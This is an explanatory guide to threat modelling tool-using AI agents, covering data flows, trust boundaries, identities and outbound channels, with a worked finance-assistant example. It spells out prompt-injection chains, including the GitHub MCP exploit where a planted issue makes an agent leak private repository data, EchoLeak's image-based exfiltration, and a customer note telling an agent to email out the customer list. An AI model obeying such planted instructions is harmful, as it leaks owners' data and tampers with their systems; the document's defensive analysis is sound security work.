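# Threat modelling AI agents: mapping data, tools, identities and outbound channels

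## Why an agent's risk lies in what it is connected to

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on what they return. A tool is a function that reads, changes or sends something, for example by searching a mailbox, updating a database or requesting a payment. Threat modelling means working out, while a system's design can still be changed, how the system could be harmed. Software engineers have done it since at least the late 1990s. The older methods are harder to apply to agents, because an agent that reads a stranger's text may follow instructions in it, using whatever tools and permissions its owner has given it.

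### The agent loop

A model without tools can only produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how such a model suggests a list of steps and a person carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. This is slow, but nothing happens until the person acts, whereas an agent uses its tools to carry out the steps itself.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software assembles a prompt from the user's goal, standing instructions, a list of available tools and facts about the working environment. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This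 repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another call. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Only the software accesses files and mailboxes directly, in response to the model's requests. It adds everything a tool returns to the context window, the text the model uses to produce its next step. This text contains instructions and data from all sources, one after another. (Engineers also use "context window" to mean the maximum length of this text.) When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, so something a tool returned early on can still influence later steps after its original wording is gone.

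Grounding data, meaning any content that informs the model's answer, fills much of the context window. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a common arrangement in which a search component finds the passages in a document collection that best match the query and adds them to the context. Emails, customer records, web pages and the agent's own saved notes enter the context by other routes.

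Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through this standard, and the application running the agent, called the host, can connect to several servers at once. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and combines what the servers supply. This protects the servers from one another, but their contents still mix in the context window, where a web page from one server can sit directly above a payroll record from another.

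Connecting a server to an agent does not bring that server under the agent's own protections. Codex runs its built-in command-line tool in a restricted environment, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside it and must enforce their own limits.

### Instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve his CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system he has no access to. The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers largely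 ended it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is data, so the database engine can never run that part as a command.

He argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. He thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix.

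Developers do label the text to show which parts come from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these parts different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity follows these labels. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to recognise which label a passage carried. The training passages had identical wording under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

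The wording of a text counted for more than the label marking its source. Text that sounds like a user's request registers largely as one, even when it arrives as tool output. The researchers traced this closely in only one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but found the same pattern in others. An attacker who controls the wording of a web page or an email therefore has more influence over the model than the developer's labels do.

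### Four questions and a diagram

Threat modelling gives this problem a structure. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?" Shostack objects to that version because it implies that a team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when it could look at the part it is changing now. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, softens the fourth question to a "good enough" job.

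The usual answer to the first question is a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five components: processes, which transform data; data stores; external entities, which are people or systems outside the owner's control; the data flows between them; and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line drawn where data or requests pass between parts that are under different control or deserve different degrees of trust. Data-flow diagrams date from the 1970s. Trust boundaries were added later, and the Shostack + Friends Blog calls them the "critical addition".

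Two boundaries on a map of an agent matter from the start. Outside content crosses the first when it enters the context window, and the model's output crosses the second when the software turns it into an action. At the second boundary, Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds that prompt assembly should be treated as a security boundary in its own right because AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, though it gives no figures for this.

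### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent read and write in them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test of this server from May 2025. Two researchers at the security company set up a test account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones.

The attack began with an issue, a bug report or request that anyone on GitHub can post on a public repository. In it, the attacker praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked for a new chapter based on the README files of all the author's repositories. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes part of the text. The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into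 a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

A reviewer who checked each part separately would have passed them all. GitHub deliberately lets strangers post issues. The server could open the private repositories because it worked on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, and it is supposed to work that way. Opening a pull request is a routine operation. The model read some text and acted on it, which is what the owner had installed it to do. The application, Claude Desktop, asks for approval before each tool call by default, though the researchers observed that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code. The harm came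 from the sequence of legitimate operations, which no single component's specification covers.

This makes Shostack's advice on scope hard to apply to agents. He recommends that each team model the part it works on, and he warns that specialists who worry about "compositional threats", which appear only when parts are combined, keep widening their analysis and produce less that anyone can act on. That advice is sensible for much software, but with an agent the combination of parts is the product, and the person who combines them may be a user who ticked three boxes in a settings menu. An automated scanner for dangerous sequences of tool calls found the chain used in the GitHub demonstration, and in July Invariant Labs (2025) presented a framework for such searches, called toxic flow analysis.

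The company also maintained that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with changes to its server. GitHub's later changes only partly support this claim. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began to block exposed credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories, but this would not catch a salary or a plan to emigrate. In December, GitHub (2025) began to strip invisible text from issues and pull requests, which would not have affected a visible request like the one in the demonstration. The same release added an optional "lockdown mode", in which the tools that read a single issue, a pull request or their comments withhold public-repository content written by people who lack permission to change the code. This stops the attack at its first step, but only for content that arrives through those tools. It also hides bug reports written by the public, even if a maintainer wants the agent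 to read them.

### The lethal trifecta and what it misses

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch private data and send it to them. The GitHub chain was possible because one server gave the agent all three capabilities.

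This is a very good first check because anyone who knows what an agent can do can apply it in a minute. The third item needs the most care. Willison points out that stolen data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, through the loading of an image, or through a link offered to the user to click. An owner who has counted only the "send email" function has probably missed other channels.

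The trifecta concerns theft of information, but an attacker may have other goals that don't require private data to leave the system. The candidate with the doctored CV gets an interview without learning anything secret. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which attackers used an email invitation to turn on a boiler. Dehghantanha's list of attackers' goals also includes running up the victim's computing bills and planting instructions in an agent's memory for later sessions.

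Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta leaves out "even nastier" risks, and he welcomes Meta's proposed fix, the Agents Rule of Two. Under that rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. The third property covers the boiler example, since it includes changing state. But the rule still allows some harm. A screening agent that reads strangers' CVs and can book interviews, but has no access to anything confidential, has only two of the properties and passes. A candidate could still get an interview by putting instructions to the agent in his CV. Meta aimed the rule at the highest-impact consequences, so this is more a limit of a three-item test than a mistake.

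A full threat model therefore has to look for two kinds of path. A disclosure path runs from an untrusted source, through a sensitive source, to a channel that reaches an outsider. A tampering path runs from an untrusted source to a tool that changes something of value, and it can exist even if it involves no secrets.

### Rating the model or rating the system

Picking the model that best resists injection and leaving the connections alone would be much simpler, and there is a serious case for it. A more resistant model lowers the risk of every agent that runs on it, including agents whose owners will never draw a map. Testers can measure resistance once and publish the result, whereas each owner has to examine their own system. Safety training already stops most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of by making the model refuse, according to the company's *Designing AI agents to resist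 prompt injection* (2026).

A rating of the model gives the same score to two agents that share it. Suppose a company uses one model twice: in a chat window that summarises whatever staff paste into it, and in an agent with access to the finance mailbox and customer database and permission to send email. The same planted instruction might fool both. The chat window would produce a bad summary, but the agent could email the customer list to a stranger. David C defines the potential impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

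The expected harm on a path is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from one success. A better model lowers the chance of success. Who can get text in front of the agent, and what the agent can reach once fooled, depend on its connections.

The model still matters, since the attack in the GitHub case would have ended if the model had refused. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, therefore goes too far in saying the model is "rarely the weak point". His narrower observation is sounder: a company that switches to a better model still has the same over-broad permissions and missing approval steps. Invariant Labs ran its demonstration on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training, and a fairly simple injection was enough. OpenAI reports that models have since become harder to fool with crude instructions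 and that attackers have moved on to methods closer to social engineering. Researchers who adapt their attacks to each defence have broken most of the defences they tried.

OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone either. It compares an agent to a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer trains the clerk but still expects some customers to deceive the clerk, so a separate system caps the refunds. The clerk's judgement and the cap are both useful, but an assessor who looked only at the clerk would not know how much money was at risk.

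### What the work produces

To answer the four questions for an agent, the team produces five things. The first two, a parts list and a map, describe what the team is working on. The parts list covers the datasets, the tools and MCP servers, the identities whose permissions the tools use, and the outbound channels, which are all the routes, intended or not, by which information can reach an outsider. The map shows how these parts connect and where the trust boundaries are. The third and fourth, a list of paths and a set of scores, show what can go wrong and how much each agent, tool and dataset contributes to it. The fifth is a treatment plan with tests, which covers the last two questions.

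For the owner of the Pac-Man repository, the parts list would have been the public issues, the private repositories, the tools that read and write both, and the one account that gave access to them all. The map would have shown an arrow from the public issues into the context window and another from there to a public pull request. Together they form a disclosure path, which a high score would have ranked near the top. The plan might have included Invariant Labs' proposed rule restricting the agent to one repository per session. To test it, the owner would plant a harmless issue modelled on the attack, ask the agent to look at the open issues, and check whether any private data became public.

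## Listing the parts and drawing the map

The owner of the Pac-Man repository could have listed its parts from memory. A company's agent is harder to describe, because different people know the facts that a threat model must bring together. The agent's builder knows which tools it has, a database's owner knows who can write to it, and the staff who use the agent know which approval prompts they click through without reading.

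The example here is an invented receivables assistant, an agent that helps a finance department collect overdue payments. *Day 05｜替一個會呼叫 Tool 的 Agent 畫 Threat Model* (roughly, "drawing a threat model for an agent that calls tools"; r00t4dog, 2026) sketches a version with two tools, which search customer accounts and send email. A clerk asks it to email a summary of overdue accounts to the finance team, but a customer has written a note in the customer database telling the agent to send the full customer list to an outside address. A fuller version of the assistant also reads a shared mailbox, a contract library and web pages, and can update the ledger.

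### Setting the scope

r00t4dog starts by writing down what must stay true. For one task, the agent may look up only the third quarter's overdue accounts and may send the summary only to the finance team. The system must refuse anything else or ask for fresh authorisation. A rule for the fuller assistant might be that it shows a customer's data only to finance staff and that customer, and changes the ledger only as a clerk has asked. A disclosure path would break the first half of this rule and a tampering path would break the second.

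The scope also needs a beginning and an end. r00t4dog's analysis runs from the clerk's request to the email service's report of what it did. It is safer to begin earlier, where outsiders' text enters a dataset, because the customer wrote the note before the clerk asked for anything. r00t4dog leaves model training, the supply chain and break-ins on the host machine to separate threat models. This keeps the map readable, but those risks are covered only if someone writes the other threat models.

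### The parts list

The last column of the list gives the acting identity, which is the user, builder or service account whose permissions a tool call uses. A service account belongs to software rather than a person.

| Part | What it holds or does | Outsiders who can write to it | Outsiders who can receive from it | Acting identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Contact details, balances, payment history, notes field | Customers, in the notes field | None | The clerk |
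| Shared mailbox | Correspondence about invoices | Anyone who sends an email | None | Service account |
| Contract library | Signed contracts with prices and payment terms | None | None | The builder, through stored credentials |
| Web pages | Public information about customers | Anyone with a website | None | None |
| Send email | Sends a message from the shared address | None | Any recipient | Service account |
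| Fetch web page | Requests a web address and returns the text | Owner of the website | Owner of the website, who sees the address requested | None |
| Update ledger | Records payments, changes due dates, writes off debts | None | None | Service account |
| Chat reply | Shows the clerk text, links and images | None | Whoever hosts a linked page or an image | None |

The tools that search customer records, the mailbox and the library can only read, so each shares a row with the dataset it searches. The chat reply is an outbound channel, which is easy to forget because it isn't a tool. To display an image in the reply, the clerk's screen requests it from whatever server the reply names, so data can leave even if the clerk clicks nothing.

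The assistant starts work only when a clerk writes to it, keeps no memory between sessions, and can call tools without anyone's approval. The company runs the assistant's two MCP servers, one for customer records and the ledger and one for the contract library. The agent platform supplies the mailbox, email and web tools, and an outside provider runs the model. Recording what an agent lacks, such as memory, is useful because a later update may add it.

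### Where to find each fact

The agent's configuration is the natural starting point. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a change log for the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists three things an attacker may look for there: embedded knowledge, tool definitions and activation triggers (the events that start a run). The defender needs the same three, which for the receivables assistant would be its datasets, its tools and a clerk's message, the only event that starts it.

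The MCP settings show which servers the agent connects to, but a server may offer more tools than the agent is supposed to use. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) maps an operations agent that queries Google's BigQuery database. Google's documentation names six tools on that server, including `execute_sql`, which can change data. The agent should use a read-only alternative. Stevens enforces this through the cloud's access settings, because checks inside the agent's program only help against a misled model, and other code in that program could use any credential the agent holds. The parts list should therefore include every tool the agent's permissions allow and note which ones its designers intended it to use.

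The identity provider, the system that manages a company's accounts and sign-ins, shows what the receivables assistant's service account has permission to open. It may not show that the assistant uses the builder's credentials for the contract library, because those calls can look like the builder's own activity. The team has to compare the configuration with the account records to notice this.

Network logs show which outside addresses the agent has contacted. They help find connections that nobody mentioned, but they don't show channels that nobody has used yet. Firewall rules and tool settings show where the agent could send data.

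The rest comes from interviews. The notes field is an ordinary text column in the database, so only someone who knows the customer portal can say that customers fill it in. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not as the design documents simplify it, and to establish where people must approve an action and how the system enforces this. Watching a clerk use the assistant for half an hour is an easy way to do that. r00t4dog adds a list of the team's unchecked assumptions, each paired with a test. For example, if everyone assumes that the agent can reach the email tool only through a gateway that checks its calls, a tester tries to call the tool directly.

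### What automatic inventories find

Some of this collection is automatic. Microsoft's Defender security portal has a table of agents registered with Agent 365, the company's service for managing them. An administrator can query the table for each agent's authentication, access control, tools, knowledge sources and orchestration settings. A separate inventory page, still in preview, lists agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry, AWS Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. For Copilot Studio agents, though, the page only supports discovery, and an administrator has to query the table to assess their security.

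The table is only as complete as the register behind it. A coding agent that an employee installs on a laptop and connects to three MCP servers may never appear in the register. The listed properties also describe the agent, not the people who supply its data. A query could show that the receivables assistant reads customer records, but not that customers can edit them.

A team can also list an agent's parts by scanning its source code. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a scanner that looks in code for model calls, tools, memory and the connections between them. On an agent with five tools, it listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. One finding was a route from a user's message, through the model, to a command line on the host machine, with no permission check on the way. Leath and Huang acknowledge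 that the scanner mainly covers the model, its data and the agent's code. Deployment, monitoring, compliance and links to other agents need information from the running system. A team that assembled its agent in a settings menu may have no code to scan.

### Agents that a vendor runs

A customer usually can't open a hosted agent's configuration, but can still learn a good deal about the agent without the vendor's help. Public documentation may list the tools, as Google's does for BigQuery. The customer's identity provider shows which permissions the customer granted when connecting the agent, and the customer's own systems can log what the agent reads.

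Audits are another source for the parts list. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents under which an outside auditor issues a one-year certificate and retests every quarter. The audit evidence includes the configuration that shows which services, programming interfaces and MCP servers an agent may reach. This covers much of the parts list, and a customer can ask a certified vendor for it. The customer should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the audit covered, because some controls are optional and the certificate alone doesn't show which of those the vendor chose.

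The remaining questions have to go to the vendor directly:

- Which outside text can enter the context window?
- Whose permissions does each tool use?
- Do replies load images from outside addresses?
- Does the agent carry memory from one user to another?
- How will customers hear about new tools?

If the vendor won't answer one of these questions, the safest course is to draw the connection and mark it as unconfirmed.

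### Drawing the map

A first sketch of the receivables assistant might look like this:

```
 clerk <---> LLM <---> finance systems
```

This drawing is accurate but leaves out almost everything an attacker would use. It omits the customers, who write some of the text that the model reads. It has one arrow for all the finance systems, so reading a balance looks the same as writing off a debt. It doesn't show which identity each call uses. It also omits the email recipients and image servers, so it shows no way for data to leave. Schneider, in the conference slides *Every Component Passed Review*, describes a diagram without an agent's internal trust boundaries as an optimistic component diagram.

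A better map has the context window at its centre:

```
 OUTSIDE               :  INSIDE THE COMPANY
                       :
 customers ------------:--> customer records --+
 anyone with email ----:--> shared mailbox ----+
 website owners -------:--> web page text -----+--> CONTEXT WINDOW --> model
                       :    contract library --+          ^              |
                       :    tool descriptions -+          |       ~~~~~~~|~~~~~~~
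                       :    clerk's request ---+          |              v
                       :                                  +------ agent software
                       :                             tool results        |
 any recipient <-------:--- send email <---------------------------------+
 website owners <------:--- fetch web page <-----------------------------+
                       :    update ledger <------------------------------+
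 image/link hosts <----:--- chat reply <---------------------------------+
```

The context window is listed separately from the model because all the inputs mix there. Tool descriptions, the short texts explaining to the model what each tool does, are also inputs. Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and one in Schneider's slides contains an instruction for the agent to pass on the contents of a secrets file.

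Tool results need their own arrow back into the context window. Without it, a fetched web page looks like the end of a task, when it is also the start of the next step. Stevens numbers the arrows, which helps a team discuss a path without pointing at the drawing. The numbering also makes it easier to see that outsiders can be on both sides of the map. The operations agent's customers write text that reaches it in tool results, and they also receive its email. The same is true of the receivables assistant's customers.

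The dotted line marks the edge of the company, and the wavy line marks the point where the model's output turns into an action. A full drawing would also put a boundary around the model, because the outside provider that runs it receives everything in the context window.

The map should also show where each tool runs. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as used by a developer who lets it answer customers' emails. OpenClaw can run shell commands inside a container with no network access, but its messaging tool and browser run outside the container and can still send data out. If the map showed all the tools in one box, the container would appear to restrict the messaging tool and browser too.

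Authority needs a second set of arrows, in another colour or on a separate sheet:

```
 clerk's sign-in ---------> customer records
 service account ---------> shared mailbox, send email, update ledger
 builder's credentials ---> contract library
 no identity -------------> fetch web page
```

r00t4dog separates the two sets because data and authority should not travel together. A search result has to return to the agent, but nothing written in it should be able to change who receives the email. For the same reason, r00t4dog doesn't count the model among the identities. The agent software makes the call and has an account, while the model's output is only a proposal. On the receivables map, the authority arrows also show that a clerk who has no access to the contract library can still get at contracts through the assistant, which the data arrows alone would not reveal.

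### What each framework makes the analyst notice

Once the map is finished, the analyst can turn to Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" Several frameworks help answer it, and they differ mainly in what they focus on.

Microsoft's STRIDE is the most widely used threat-modelling method. The analyst checks the elements of a data-flow diagram for the six kinds of threat that make up its name: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem.

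OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has two lists. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) describes seventeen threats and provides questions for choosing among them, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a shorter list, which pairs most of its ten risks with a known incident. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques. In Schneider's method, the analyst follows one malicious input through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents.

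| Framework | What it brings out in the receivables assistant | What the analyst can still overlook |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Forged senders in the mailbox; ledger changes that nobody can trace to a clerk | A chain of steps that each look acceptable |
| MAESTRO | Missing logs; the outside company that runs the model | The path that connects the layers |
| OWASP's seventeen threats | Misuse of the email tool; a service account with too much access | Where in this agent each threat would arise |
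| OWASP's Top 10 | A customer's note that replaces the clerk's goal | An attack that fits under two headings |
| MITRE ATLAS | Data leaving through an ordinary tool call | Harm without an attacker |
| Schneider's five zones | The whole route from the note to the outgoing email | Entry points for which nobody wrote a scenario |

Schneider uses EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to argue against relying on STRIDE alone. Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated the attack in 2025 by sending an email containing invisible instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of recent mail, Copilot retrieved that email and built an image address containing sensitive text. The user's browser then sent the text out by loading the image. Microsoft has since fixed this on its servers. As in the GitHub case, every part passes when Schneider reviews it separately.

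He grants that STRIDE catches the attack if the analyst applies it to the whole path. The drawing probably matters more than the choice of framework. A map with one box marked "LLM" has no arrows to examine. If the map shows the customer's note entering the context window and an email leaving the company, an analyst using STRIDE will identify tampering at the first arrow and information disclosure at the second, and then only has to connect them.

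Threat lists give a team shared names for attacks, but the names can mislead. The OWASP announcement uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijacking and the GitHub MCP exploit as its example of a supply-chain vulnerability, although the two attacks work in much the same way. A team that took the supply-chain label literally would look for a corrupted component, but the GitHub attack worked without one.

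MAESTRO's layers have a similar problem. In one passage Leath and Huang list the agent's ability to act under the third layer, and in another they list its tools under the fourth. The layers are more useful at the end, when the team can use them, as Schneider does, to check for anything it has forgotten, such as logging or deployment.

ATLAS has the advantage of starting from what attackers do. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In May, MITRE (2026) described code for simulating such attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. ATLAS entries may therefore eventually come with ready-made tests.

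However, considering only attackers misses accidents, which Van hamme and colleagues include as a separate source of threats. In their example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent's database command leaves out "unpaid", so it cancels paid ones too. The receivables assistant could write off the wrong debts in the same way, even with no malicious text anywhere on the map.

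Most teams can reasonably start by following scenarios across the map, then apply STRIDE to the arrows those scenarios didn't touch, and finally check for gaps with an OWASP list and MAESTRO's layers. No experiment has compared this order with others, but it starts with the method that follows whole paths.

### How many threats the methods find

There is little evidence on completeness, but one test used a system rather like the receivables assistant. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a small company whose software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. They applied three methods designed for AI systems and compared the results with another OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. One of the ten categories didn't apply to this system.

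Of the other nine, the two best methods covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, data poisoning and excessive use of computing resources. The third method, which builds on STRIDE, missed prompt injection. None of the three found any supply-chain threats, unsafe handling of the model's output, or "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. On the receivables map, these gaps would fall largely on the email tool and the ledger, where the assistant can do the most damage.

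The researchers studied only one system and used their own judgement to assign findings to categories, leaving out unclear matches. The methods were still useful to the company, where one of the seven developers surveyed called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite two earlier studies. One found that analysts using STRIDE tend to overlook threats. Another found that written descriptions of a system are sometimes more useful than data-flow diagrams for judging whether an analysis is complete, which is a good reason to keep the parts list with the finished diagram.

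### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can turn a map into a list of threats within minutes, and the best results are impressive. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two applications deliberately built with a total of 70 known weaknesses. The threats it listed covered 65 of them. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram without a language model, covered 39 and missed all ten weaknesses in a bank's AI customer support.

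The figure of 65 combines two runs on the banking application, which had 63 of the weaknesses. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of those 63 with only the data-flow diagram, 54 with one additional document, and 52 with a second. Merging the two documented runs gave 58, so it seems worthwhile to repeat the analysis and combine the results. The researchers counted only the weaknesses covered and treated other plausible threats as valid, so the test doesn't show how much irrelevant material a reader would have to sort through.

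Eight experts reviewed threat models that *Auspex* (2025), another drafting tool, had produced from diagrams. They mostly agreed that the scenarios were realistic, but a set of realistic scenarios can still leave out the most important one.

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, got a less favourable result than Adamov's team. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools did poorly compared with the people, especially on the threats that experts had found. Part of the difference may come from what each study measured the tools against. Known weaknesses in a training application tend to be of familiar types, whereas the threats an expert finds are often specific to one system. Mollaeefar and colleagues also matched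 threats using software that compares the meaning of sentences, while an expert did the matching for Adamov's team. Stronger models have appeared since both tests, so neither result is a good estimate of what a drafting tool can do now.

Teams that don't want to send a map of their weaknesses to an outside provider may prefer to run a small model on their own machines. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight such models in 52 configurations on a narrow task, sorting six threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not reliably enough for this work, and extra training on security or telecoms text didn't consistently help. Some models invented categories.

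Other tools try to improve the draft by changing the framework behind it. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, adds a seventh category to STRIDE, for attacks specific to agents, and identifies threats directly from an image of the diagram. But if the diagram doesn't show that customers can write in the notes field, a drafting tool may suggest prompt injection in general terms without identifying that field as open to outsiders. The team should therefore supply the parts list along with the diagram, then check each suggested threat against a specific arrow. If a suggestion matches no arrow, either it is irrelevant or the map is missing an arrow.

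## Rating the data the agent reads

The receivables assistant reads four datasets into its context window: customer records, the shared mailbox, the contract library and web pages. An attacker might plant instructions in a dataset or try to steal its contents, so the team asks who can put text into each one and who would be harmed if it leaked.

A dataset is an untrusted source if a possible attacker can get text into it, and a sensitive source if its disclosure would do harm. A dataset is often one but not the other. Public web pages are untrusted because anyone can publish one, but they hold nothing worth stealing, while a signed contract is sensitive but not untrusted. Many companies already grade their documents as public, internal or confidential, but those grades only reflect the harm disclosure would do. A mailbox and the minutes of a board meeting can both be graded "confidential",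 even though strangers can put text into the mailbox and not into the minutes.

A text is "untrusted" because of who could have written it, even if it is true and its writer meant well. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets and code repositories as content an outsider may control. That outsider may be an ordinary business. Automation Switch reports second-hand that Microsoft observed 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant text in AI memories over 60 days in early 2026.

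### Secrecy, integrity and the lattice

Both questions are much older than language models. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote rules for keeping military secrets on shared computers. Under these rules, a program may not read data above its clearance or copy what it has read to where people with a lower clearance could see it. In 1977, their colleague Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect data from corruption. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data more trustworthy than itself.

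A disclosure path breaks Bell and LaPadula's rule on copying because it carries sensitive data to an outsider. A tampering path breaks Biba's policy because it lets a stranger's text change something valuable, such as the ledger.

Biba's strict policy would make the receivables assistant useless, since an agent trusted to update the ledger could never open a customer's email. Biba also described a softer version, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. This suits a context window well because once the assistant has opened a stranger's email, its later output deserves no more trust than that email, even though the session started with the clerk's request.

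Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such rules a common mathematical form. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. Information may flow only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive as the information's own. For any two labels, exactly one least restrictive label covers both, and anything computed from two pieces of data gets that label. There is also exactly one most restrictive label that both cover. Mathematicians call an ordering with these two properties a lattice.

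For an agent's data, the label has two parts, and the combining rule is short:

```
trust(mix)       = the lowest trust among the inputs
sensitivity(mix) = the highest sensitivity among the inputs
```

Security engineers call the mark that this rule spreads "taint". They apply it to data from an untrusted source and to everything that data may have influenced.

### One customer record and one contract

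Suppose a clerk asks the assistant whether a customer, Harrow Tiles, is late paying. The customer's record shows an invoice for €18,400 that is 47 days old. The contract allows 45 days. The assistant reads both and answers that the payment is two days late.

| Text | Who can write it | Trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and payment history | The finance system | Trusted | Sensitive |
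| Notes field | The customer | Untrusted | Not sensitive |
| The whole record | Both | Untrusted | Sensitive |
| The contract | The company's lawyers | Trusted | Sensitive |
| The assistant's answer | The model, from all of the above | Untrusted | Sensitive |

The answer is untrusted even though it contains none of the words in the notes field, because the model had the note in its context window when it wrote the answer. An instruction in the note could have made the model report the invoice as paid. The contract in the library keeps its old label because the assistant only read it.

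The label "sensitive" is rather coarse, since Harrow Tiles may see its own balance but other customers may not. Denning's lattice can handle this if each label includes the set of customers whose data the text contains. When two texts are combined, the new label includes every customer from both sets. A summary that covers Harrow Tiles and one other customer is labelled with both names, so the assistant may send it to finance staff but to neither customer.

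A practical objection to the combining rule is that labels only ever get worse. Almost every session of the receivables assistant opens a customer record and so becomes untrusted and sensitive within a step or two, and a label that almost every session shares is not much help. A team can instead label smaller pieces of data, such as single fields, and give the agent only those a task needs. It can also deliberately raise the trust of a text. A clerk can read the text and vouch for it, or software can reduce a customer's message to a date or an amount, which may be false but cannot contain an instruction. Some systems enforce labels while the agent runs, but a team can apply the rule on paper without one.

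### Labels that are easy to get wrong

The customer database needs the label of its least trusted field, even though the company owns it and runs it on its own servers behind its own sign-in. Only the notes column takes text from outsiders, but the search tool returns whole records, so the notes reach the model every time. If the company changed the tool to leave out the notes, the team could rate the remaining fields separately, after checking whether customers can also edit their own names and addresses.

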